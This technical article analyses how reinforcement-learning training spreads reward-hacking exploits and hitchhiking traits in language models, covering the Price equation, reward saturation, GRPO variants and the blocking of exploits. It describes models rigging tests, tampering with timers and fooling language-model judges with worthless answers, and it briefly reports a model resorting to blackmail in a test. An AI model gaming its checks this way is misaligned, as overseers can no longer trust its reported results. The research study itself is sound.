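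Prime Intellect's experiments with "silver" also support the idea that a task the model can steadily improve on slows an exploit. When the model earned the visible part of the reward only by meeting every requirement at once, which it almost never did, the word took over at step 38. With partial credit for each of seven requirements, the visible score could improve gradually, and the word took over at step 77. When only the easiest requirement counted, which the model met from the start, the word took over at step 47. All three takeovers came within 100 steps, so the honest task delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

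Shared parameters may contribute to this effect. Schaul and colleagues found that when small networks learn several tasks at once, progress on one task can stall or reverse progress on another until the first is nearly learned. The second task then starts from a low success rate and may plateau for a long time. Honest learning could hold back a competing exploit in the same way, so that the exploit begins to spread only after honest performance stops improving.

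The order of the training problems also affects when hacking sets in. In Deng and colleagues' runs, putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few honest successes compete with an exploit the model has already found. They used their simulator to choose four other orders and tested these in real training. On average, the onset of hacking came 97% later with these orders than with four standard ones, and the models solved about 5% more problems honestly before it.

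The honest solution wins permanently only if the exploit earns no more reward on average. This holds when the exploit often fails or when a grader reliably catches and penalizes it. If the two earn the same, the honest solution must also start out more likely to be sampled. If the exploit earns more, the honest solution wins only if training stops sampling the exploit or ends before the exploit overtakes it.

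## Does training push behavior that the reward ignores to extremes?

A reward depends on only a few properties of an output. The grader for a programming task may check whether the program passes its tests and ignore how long it is, how many comments it has and how politely the model presents it. Russell remarked that an ideal maximizer would often set such ignored variables to extreme values. Gradient training changes them too, but through a different mechanism. When an update makes an output more common, it also makes all of that output's properties more common, including those that did not affect the reward.

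### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact formula for this change. In the paper, a trait is any measurable property of a prompt and its output. A scoring function s gives each output a trait score, such as its number of words, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over all outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

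Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability, so that an output that goes from 10% to 15% has an ω of 1.5. The average of ω under the old probabilities is always 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. The new trait level is the average of ω times the new score, again under the old probabilities. If the score changes from s to s + Δs, subtracting the old trait level gives

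ΔT = average of (ω × s) − average of s + average of (ω × Δs)

Since ω averages 1, the first two terms together are the covariance of ω and s:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to grow more. The last term covers changes in the score. It is zero for a property of the text, such as word count, because the update doesn't change how many words a given text has. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, since an update may change how the network represents the same text.

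For example, suppose a model can answer a question in four ways, and the trait is using a table. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. One update makes the correct answers 1.5 times as likely and the wrong ones half as likely.

| Output | Reward | Uses a table | Old probability | ω | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| B | 1 | no | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
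| C | 0 | yes | 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
| D | 0 | no | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |

The share of answers with a table rises from 60% to 70%. The Price equation gives the same increase, since the average of ω × s is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is 0.1 above the old level of 0.6. Tables don't affect the reward, but they become more common because 80% of the correct answers have one, compared with 40% of the wrong answers. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", where training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not target by shifting probability between outputs with and without it.

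In this example, ω equals 1 plus the output's advantage, which is replicator dynamics with a learning rate η of 1. Under that rule, Cov(ω, s) is η times the covariance between the trait and the reward, so the average of a trait uncorrelated with reward doesn't change.

A trait that correlates with reward does not necessarily go to an extreme. If every update multiplies the probabilities of correct answers with a table and correct answers without one by the same factor, their ratio stays at 4 to 1. The share of all answers with a table can then never exceed 80%, which was the share of correct answers that had one at the start.

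Plain gradient ascent goes further because it favors the more common of two equally rewarded outputs, as Barzdukas and colleagues proved. If each of the four outputs has its own logit, more than 98% of correct answers use a table by the time 99% of answers are correct. If A had started at 10% and B at 40%, the same rule would have driven tables toward zero. This rule can therefore push an ignored trait to an extreme, but the starting policy determines which one, and both extremes earn the same reward.

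### Wrong hints and internal features

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy stored as a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each action had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of earning a reward. Each action also either had or lacked a fixed trait, and a parameter γ set how strongly the trait was associated with quality. Over 2,000 updates of group-relative training, the trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when γ was negative, although the rewards were the same in every case.

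The strength of the association limits how extreme the trait can become. Suppose half of all actions have the trait and γ is 0.5. A policy that always took the best of its 16 actions would show the trait on about 84% of prompts. If γ were 0.9, it would show the trait on more than 99%. The trait cannot spread if none of the actions has it, just as training cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never tries.

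In a second experiment, a trait did go to an extreme. Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question had four options and, except in some runs, a hint like "Another person suggested D." The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 for any other, whatever the hint was. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update, and the model answered each question eight times.

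The team then measured how much the trained models relied on hints, using 512 other questions with two different wrong hints for each. The measure is how much more often a model picks a wrong option when the hint suggests it than when the hint suggests another wrong option. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, ended near 0 on this measure.

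The accuracy of guessing explains where the change occurs. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, while a model that copies the hint is right as often as the hint is. For a model that starts out guessing, the covariance between following the hint and earning the reward is h/4 − 1/16, where h is the accuracy of the hints. This covariance is 0.0625 when hints are right 50% of the time, zero at 25%, and −0.0375 at 10%.

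Following hints is therefore a borderline case of an ignored trait. The reward formula does not mention hints, but copying them earned reward during training, whereas the tables in the four-output example earned nothing. By the earlier definition, copying is closer to an exploit. Correct arithmetic would have earned even more, but a small model that has to answer within 16 tokens (word fragments) has little room for intermediate steps, so copying was presumably much easier to learn.

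The effects on traits inside a network were less dramatic. Soubki and colleagues studied a model with 2 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They chose the five features that correlated most positively with correct answers before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained only the later layers of the network on grade-school word problems, so that the feature scores for any given text stayed fixed.

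Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became stronger and the negatively correlated ones weaker, while the uncorrelated ones changed little. The changes leveled off after three to five updates, even though the model's accuracy kept improving. This counts against the idea that any correlation with reward will push a trait to an extreme. But the run was short, and the correlations were modest to begin with, about 0.25 to 0.27 for the positive features and −0.37 to −0.40 for the negative ones.

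In all three experiments, the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. Since the equation is true by definition, the match mainly shows that a sample of outputs is enough to estimate its terms. Calculating ω requires the updated policy, so the equation can explain a change only after the update. More informatively, a feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted which way the feature would move.

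### How a trait spreads without earning reward

In the four-output example, each output grew according to its own reward. In a neural network, shared parameters mean that an output can also become more common because training rewarded a different one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), an analysis of how models collapse onto a single strategy, derives an update rule that includes this effect. In simplified form, it is

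relative change in π(i) ≈ η × sum over outputs j of [ π(j) × K(i, j) × A(j) ] + noise

Here A(j) is the advantage of output j, and K(i, j) measures how strongly an update on output j affects output i, which may answer a different prompt. The noise comes from the particular batch of rollouts. If K(i, j) is positive, rewarding j makes i more common, even if i would receive no reward itself.

Suppose a model learns to sound certain while training on programming tasks, because its confident answers tend to contain working code. If K is positive between those answers and confident answers about medicine, the model will also sound more certain about medicine, even though nobody graded its medical answers.

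This kind of spread can be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behavior, including in domains outside the training. This is evidence that traits spread between domains, but it isn't evidence that they become extreme in the new domains.

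A trait can also spread through outputs that don't visibly show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, often written by another model, the teacher. A version of Google's Gemini trained only this way got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out training examples with undesirable properties often worked surprisingly poorly.

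Engels and Nanda traced these two behaviors largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both behaviors, but dropping the prompts did not. Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so the finding does not directly concern policy gradients. But if reinforcement learning can spread traits in the same way, a developer who checks only which visible traits correlate with high reward will miss some of the traits that training spreads.

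Chance can also move a trait, because each update uses only a few rollouts. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a table and tables have nothing to do with correctness. If two of eight attempts succeed, there is a one-in-four chance that both contain a table, and the update will then usually favor tables. It is equally likely that neither does, and the update will then usually disfavor them. These random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 updates, random pushes of equal size typically leave a net effect of about 100 pushes, whereas a consistent correlation with reward would add up to 10,000.

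Given enough time, chance alone can still produce an extreme. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) showed that a minimal model of a learner retrained on its parent's output exactly follows the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of random genetic change in a population. Suppose each generation learns from 100 outputs of the last, and 20% of outputs have some trait at first. The share with the trait typically shifts by about 4 percentage points in the first generation and keeps changing at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, which takes about 100 generations on average. The share has a 20% chance of ending at 100%. Policy gradient training should drift much more slowly, because each update takes only a small step instead of copying the sample.

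A toy experiment suggests that separate training runs can produce very different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Some trained models claimed human-like feelings, one type of persona was a loyal party member, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. Before this training, the model always called itself Qwen, its real name, but trained versions took on identities such as Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

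Half of Zhong's runs used one wording of the request for a reward and half used another. Much of the variety within each half must still be due to chance, but a model that sets its own reward can turn a small random change into a lasting preference, because it may begin to reward whatever it has drifted toward. A fixed reward that ignored the trait would not amplify random changes like this.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

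The Price equation measures how much a trait changed, but its single covariance combines the effects of reward, shared parameters and chance. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. The paper is from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, with some co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

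Most arguments about which traits training favors have been qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them with numbers. If developers can identify the pressure that makes an unwanted trait more common, they can change the training that causes it. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. To see why this is plausible, suppose a training run has 10,000 rollouts. If they are all in one environment, training can reinforce a strategy that works only there up to 10,000 times. If they are split equally across 100 environments, training can reinforce each such local strategy at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that works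 everywhere up to 10,000 times.

This reasoning holds only if shared parameters carry the habit from one environment to another. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. But varied training doesn't necessarily favor only undesirable habits. One commenter on the toy model pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalizes well too.

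More varied training should also weaken hitchhiking that depends on accidental correlations within a subject. If tables accompany correct answers in accounting but wrong answers in another subject, training on both pushes the use of tables in opposite directions, and the two effects partly cancel because the subjects share parameters. A trait that accompanies high reward in every subject should still be reinforced, because no subject pushes against it.

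### When training acts like an ideal maximizer

An ideal maximizer has a reason to push an ignored variable to an extreme only if doing so frees resources for the objective, whereas training responds to differences among the outputs that the policy actually produces. The two therefore agree in some situations and not in others:

| Ignored variable | Ideal maximizer | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
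| Competes with the reward, and outputs vary in it | Sets it to an extreme | Moves it toward the same extreme |
| Competes with the reward, but outputs hardly vary in it | Sets it to an extreme | Barely moves it |
| Does not compete, but is more common in rewarded outputs | Has no preference | Makes it more common |
| Neither competes nor correlates with the reward | Has no preference | Moves it only through shared parameters or chance |

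The Price equation shows how fast training moves a variable that competes with the reward. Under replicator dynamics, the change per update is

ΔT = η × b × Var(s)

where b is the average change in reward for each extra unit of the trait, and Var(s) measures how much outputs vary in the trait.

Suppose a model can write 1,000 words per problem, which it divides between its working and an explanation for the user. The grader checks only the final answer. The explanation averages 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and each word moved from the explanation to the working raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.01 percentage points. With η = 1, the average explanation shrinks by 0.0001 × 2,500, or 0.25 words, per update. If nothing else changed, it would be gone after about 800 updates. With a standard deviation of 5 words, this would take 100 times as long. An ideal maximizer would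 leave out the explanation immediately in both cases.

Training pushes a behavior to its extreme only if the trade-off continues that far. If no problem needs more than 900 words of working, cutting the explanation below 100 words earns no extra reward, so b falls to zero and this pressure stops. Pan and colleagues' highway-merging task had no such stopping point, because every car that stayed on the ramp helped the highway traffic.

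The opposite disagreement, in which training moves a variable that an ideal maximizer has no reason to touch, is easier to correct, because changing the variable costs no reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty of λ times the trait score from the reward. Under replicator dynamics, this changes the covariance that drives the trait to

Cov(R − λs, s) = Cov(R, s) − λ Var(s)

where R is the original reward. In the four-output example, the covariance is 0.1 and the variance of the trait is 0.24, so a penalty of about 0.42 per table keeps the share of tables at 60% in the first update. The share of correct answers then rises from 50% to about 71%, compared with 75% without the penalty, so the correction slows learning even though tables have no effect on correctness. It also requires a developer to have noticed the trait and found a way to score it.

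## Does the pressure stop when the reward reaches its maximum?

According to the classical argument, capping a reward doesn't prevent extreme behavior, because an agent that gets the maximum reward for filling a cauldron still prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance. Gradient training also favors the higher success rate, but the strength of its updates depends on how often attempts still fail, whereas an ideal maximizer acts on any difference, however small. The training pressure is therefore weak at saturation, when nearly all rollouts earn the maximum reward.

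### The last fraction of a percent

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p, a single logit sets p, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training pressure on the logit is the gradient of the average reward, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%.

Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In very large groups, this changes the pull to √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.0995 when the success rate p is 99%. But real groups are small, and at that success rate about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure and so provide no signal.

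Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact strength of the update for a group of any size. If k of G attempts pass, it is

√(k(G − k)) / G

A group with seven passes and one failure has a strength of 0.33, not far below the maximum of 0.5 for an even split. Training therefore responds strongly to a rare failure when one appears, but most groups don't contain one. Averaging over all possible groups gives the following pulls:

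| Success rate | Plain gradient | Very large groups | Groups of eight | Groups of eight that all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.026 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0026 | 99.2% |

Plain gradient ascent takes about 108 units of time to go from 50% to 99%, where a unit is again 1/η updates. Going from 99.9% to 99.99%, as the cauldron agent readily does, takes about 9,000 units, or about 3,400 with groups of eight.

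Groups without a signal are common even before a model masters its tasks. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems that a Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be unanimous, including groups in which every attempt fails. In their simulated training run, the unanimous share rose toward 100% as success rates improved.

### Does the remaining pull favor an exploit?

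Suppose an honest solution passes 99% of the time and an exploit always passes. The exploit's lead in reward, D, is then only 0.01. According to the growth equation for plain gradient ascent, the exploit takes about 10,800 units to go from 1% to 50% of attempts, 100 times as long as when honest attempts always fail. With groups of eight, it takes about 4,100 units.

These figures assume that the honest solution stays at 99%. If training keeps improving it, and the two solutions share no parameters, the exploit's lead shrinks over time. Under plain gradient ascent, the honest failure rate after t more units is about 1/(100 + t), and the exploit's lead, added up over that time, is

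ln(1 + t/100)

The total must reach about 108 for the exploit to make up 50% of attempts. After a million units the total is only 9.2, and the exploit has grown from 1% of attempts to about 1.1%, because the honest solution removes the exploit's advantage so quickly.

With a pass-or-fail reward, then, the leftover pressure mostly fades. It pulls in the direction the classical premise predicts, but the premise fails in practice. The main exception is a task on which honest attempts cannot get arbitrarily close to a 100% pass rate. If an unreliable test rejects 1% of correct programs at random, for example, a model can remove those failures by rigging the test but not by programming better. The pull toward rigging the test then lasts as long as training does.

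Saturation also doesn't remove an exploit that has already become dominant. If a policy passes every time by rigging the tests, all its advantages are zero, so the reward doesn't push it back toward solving the task legitimately.

### Supervised training after the last error

Supervised training can keep changing a model after it gets every example right, because the usual loss also depends on confidence. A linear classifier, for instance, sorts examples into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. If it classifies them all correctly, doubling the weights lowers the loss without changing any decision. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

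Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t is the number of updates and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ gives the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The nearest examples determine the boundary because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance.

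After t updates, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the margin's shortfall from its maximum has shrunk only in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand updates to a million roughly halves it. Similarly, under plain gradient ascent, the pass-or-fail policy's failure rate eventually falls like 1/t while its logit grows like log t.

Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in an image-recognition network. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the size of the weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on new images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, as one would expect if the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

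Here training keeps increasing certainty, as the cauldron agent does, and the weights become extreme. But the decisions don't become extreme. The classifier settles on the boundary that is as far as possible from the examples on both sides.

The proof assumes a linear model, data that a linear boundary can separate, a small fixed step size and a loss whose slope shrinks exponentially. It extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the network's on-off units stop switching. The result also depends on the optimizer. In one experiment, Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, converged to a different boundary. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) showed that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the widest margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*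 (2023) extended the result to large constant step sizes.

Other losses, such as squared error, can reach exactly zero. A large network then usually has many zero-loss solutions, which can form a continuous surface in parameter space. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, showed that gradient noise can make the parameters drift along this surface. The noise repeatedly moves the parameters slightly off the surface, and the gradient pushes them back. Because the surface curves, these displacements don't fully cancel. The drift per update is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so it takes about 1/η² updates to become significant, or around a million when η is 0.001.

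The direction of the drift depends on the noise. If training adds random errors to the correct answers, the parameters drift toward flatter regions, where small parameter changes affect the loss less. In a simple model with d possible inputs, of which only κ matter, this drift recovers the true solution from a number of examples proportional to κ log d, while gradient descent without the noise can need a number proportional to d. In this case, training past zero loss makes the solution simpler.

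The theory assumes a smooth surface of solutions and a learning rate close to zero, and Li and colleagues left Adam and momentum for later work. It also requires a source of noise. With squared error and no mistakes in the training answers, each example's gradient is zero once the model fits them all, so this drift stops. In reinforcement learning, a group of answers that all receive the same reward also provides no noise, although an unreliable grader would.

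### Training on problems that a model already solves

*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 4,300 mathematics problems, using only those that a model had solved in all eight of its initial attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9, and the larger model's from 35.8 to 38.7.

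Training had some effect because a model that passes a problem eight times in a row may still fail it sometimes. A model with a 90% success rate on a problem will pass eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, so training on that problem can still produce failures to learn from.

Yang and colleagues also tried to restore the missing signal. One method added imaginary failures to each unanimous group, which gave every real attempt a positive advantage. With two imaginary failures per group, the larger model's average fell to 32.9, below its score before training. With three, the smaller model's average rose to 30.7. Using wrong solutions written by the model as the failures worked better, raising the smaller model's average to 31.5 and the larger model's to 41.2. Rewarding every success equally adds pressure but doesn't show which successes are better.

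*Too Correct to Learn* (2026) reported large gains from forcing a model to explore unusual continuations of its answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 15.1 points higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than one trained with GRPO. But Yang and colleagues found that the method did worse than GRPO on the larger model in their comparison, averaging 36.8. These studies measured accuracy, so they offer little evidence about whether training past saturation encourages exploits.

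*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a model trained on a single mathematics problem, with 1,024 attempts per update. Accuracy on that problem saturated within 100 updates, but accuracy on test problems kept improving. After millions of rollouts, the model's reasoning on the training problem had become long, unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to other problems remained normal and accurate.

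The garbled text that appeared after saturation is extreme, but there is no sign that it made success more certain. It looks more like drift in a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Training on one example may also be a special case, because the same experiments showed no continued improvement after saturation when the model was trained on a full set of problems.

### What keeps the pressure going in practice

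Commercial rewards often include small terms for length or style. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when every answer is correct, these terms dominate the advantage and can lead to reward hacking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0001 per word, and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. A correct answer that is 100 words shorter earns 0.01 more, and its advantage rises by that amount divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of the answers in the group are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the advantage rises by about 0.02. If all are correct, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantage rises by 1.

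Saturation has made the length term 50 times as strong. Answers will generally get shorter until further cuts cause enough failures to cancel the gain.

A length term can also have its own cap. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that applies no length penalty to answers of up to 16,384 tokens, so there is no pressure to make those answers shorter. The penalty grows to its maximum over the next 4,096 tokens.

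*DAPO* is better known for discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. It keeps sampling problems until the batch contains only groups with a mix of both. Adding this filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

The filter also removes most of the fading. With groups of eight and a success rate of 99%, it raises the average strength per group used in training from 0.026 to 0.33, and the strength is still 0.33 at a success rate of 99.9%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% then takes about 7 units of updates instead of 3,400, but as many rollouts as without the filter, because the filter discards nearly all of them. Of the common methods, filtering comes closest to the cauldron agent's persistence.

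In a mixed set of problems, the filter has less effect on those that are nearly solved. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the filter discards most of the very easy and very hard groups, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. The evidence on its benefits is also mixed. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around update 75, and the filter hindered further improvement after that.

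Other methods reduce the weight of nearly solved problems. The training in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides by the average reward instead of the standard deviation. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the failure then has an advantage of −1 instead of −2.65. This training also replaces unanimous groups with new problems.

Details of the update rule can change a model's behavior even when reward is barely improving. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified two biases in GRPO, one of which comes from dividing each answer's contribution by its length. A failed answer with an advantage of −2.65 gets a penalty of 0.00265 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00066 if it has 4,000. Training therefore favors long answers among the failures and short ones among the successes.

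In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO answers kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. A corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removed the division by answer length and controlled length better. It also removed the division by the standard deviation, which causes the second bias, the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems that Lambert noted. Without that division, the update from a group with seven successes out of eight has a strength of 0.11 instead of 0.33, so the pressure fades sooner. Neither bias affects a group whose answers all get the same reward.

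Training also tends to make a policy less random, which can stop progress before the reward reaches its maximum. Entropy, written H, measures this randomness and is zero for a policy that always makes the same choice. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R followed

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are fitted constants. On this formula, performance improves as entropy falls but cannot exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. Entropy usually fell sharply early in training, because the updates mostly strengthened choices that were already likely.

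This relationship doesn't hold in all training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that entropy rises if unlikely answers earn the reward and likely ones don't. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy to further training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. Entropy increased when its experiments excluded these tokens.

Developers often try to restore randomness so that learning can continue, but the added randomness can also restart the search for exploits. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to Cui and colleagues' methods, reports that limiting the updates that most reduce entropy raised average results over GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

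Adding harder tasks is probably the most important source of renewed pressure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that in pass-or-fail training, a model learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures, so developers have reason to replace tasks the model has mastered. Honest attempts fail more often on the new tasks, so an exploit that works on both old and new tasks has a larger advantage over honest attempts on the new ones. Although the reward on each task has a maximum, a training run that keeps adding harder tasks may never saturate.

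### Scores without a maximum

Some rewards have no practical ceiling. A program can run faster, a business simulation can earn more profit, and a reward model can rate an answer slightly higher. Group-relative training keeps applying pressure as long as the scores in a group differ, however slightly. If eight programs have evenly spaced running times, the fastest has an advantage of about 1.53 whether the times span one second or a hundredth of a second.

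Learned rewards can keep pushing a model in a direction that is no longer useful, such as toward the very long answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' most confident predictions closely followed answer length, even when the predictions were wrong.

Adding such a score to a pass-or-fail reward can keep the reward from saturating. When Yang and colleagues added a reward model's rating to the reward on their saturated problems, the larger model averaged 40.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 38.7 under ordinary GRPO. The rating helped by distinguishing between correct answers, but with much longer training the model could also learn to exploit the rating's errors.

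Developers can make the opposite change by setting a threshold. Suppose any correct program that runs in under two seconds earns the full reward. Once the model reliably writes programs that meet this limit without tampering with the timer, tampering earns no extra reward.

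## When one exploit is blocked, does training move to the next?

A developer who finds an exploit can penalize it or make it impossible. An ideal maximizer then takes the best remaining option, as when the AI in Arbital's example switched from heroin to cocaine. A trained policy instead moves toward options that it already samples and that earn more than its average reward. These may include a close variant of the exploit, the honest solution, or both.

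### Where the lost probability goes

Because probabilities add up to 1, making an exploit less likely makes other outputs more likely. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in 60% of attempts, the honest solution in 30% and a variant of the exploit in 10%. If an update lowers only the exploit's logit until its probability is 20%, the honest solution rises to 60% and the variant to 20%, because their ratio stays at 3 to 1.

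A real update changes the other logits too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that penalizing a sampled word raises the logit of every alternative in proportion to its current probability. If the same holds for whole solutions, the honest solution's logit rises three times as much as the variant's, and the honest solution gets more than three-quarters of the lost probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) also proves that the lost probability goes mainly to the other common options.

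*e3* (2025) shows that penalizing a wrong action that the policy is very likely to take moves probability to actions it has rarely tried. Blocking an exploit that makes up nearly all attempts can therefore restart the search for both honest solutions and other exploits.

Penalties can work well when the likely alternatives are sound. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems solely by penalizing its wrong answers. It solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched models trained with PPO or GRPO. But a penalty doesn't show which alternative is honest. If a grader accepts another exploit, training reinforces that exploit too.

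### Honest solution, exploit A and exploit B

Suppose a policy solves a task honestly in 90% of attempts, uses exploit A in 9% and uses exploit B in 1%. Honest attempts earn 0.5 on average because half of them fail. A always works and earns 1, and B earns 0.9. Under replicator dynamics, the probability of option i after time t is

πᵢ(t) ∝ πᵢ(0) × e^(rᵢt)

where rᵢ is its reward and one unit of time is again 1/η updates. Once the developer penalizes A, it earns 0.

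| Situation | Honest | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Time 10, no penalty | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| Time 10, A penalized from the start | 62% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| Time 15, A penalized from the start | 18% | under 0.1% | 82% |
| Time 15, A penalized from time 10 | 15% | 18% | 67% |

Without a penalty, A overtakes the honest solution after 4.6 units. With a penalty from the start, the honest solution stays ahead until B overtakes it after 11.2 units.

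Penalizing A does not change the ratio of B to the honest solution, which depends only on those two options' rewards. B therefore gains on the honest solution even while A dominates, rising from one-ninetieth as common to about three-fifths as common by time 10. If the developer waits until time 10 to penalize A, B becomes the most common option 3.6 time units later. A harsher penalty, which lowers A's reward to −1, shortens this to 1.7 units because A declines faster.

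Training settles permanently on the honest solution if that solution gets more reward than B. If B's reward were only 0.4, honest attempts would become the most common again about 5.4 units after the late penalty. Training would also eventually settle on the honest solution if the model learned to succeed in more than 90% of honest attempts. But a policy that nearly always uses A makes few honest attempts to learn from, which is another reason to block A early.

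Plain gradient ascent amplifies rare options slowly, so the honest solution has more time. Without A, B would take about 250 units to overtake the honest solution, instead of 11.

### Experiments that block exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what happens when a developer blocks one exploit and leaves others open. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge its answers. Language-model judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or an unsupported claim to be correct. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. An exploit's exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of rollouts per update. For example, an exploit that appears in 4% of 256 rollouts and that the judge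 accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6 rewarded rollouts per update.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The team then repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one exploit. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit took hold as in the original run, which was a different one. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold, and another took hold instead, only 10 updates later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other.

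In one of these two runs, the replacement was the exploit with the next-highest exposure. In the other, it was the one ranked just below that. The judge accepted the skipped exploit 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's outputs overall, so that exploit had almost no advantage.

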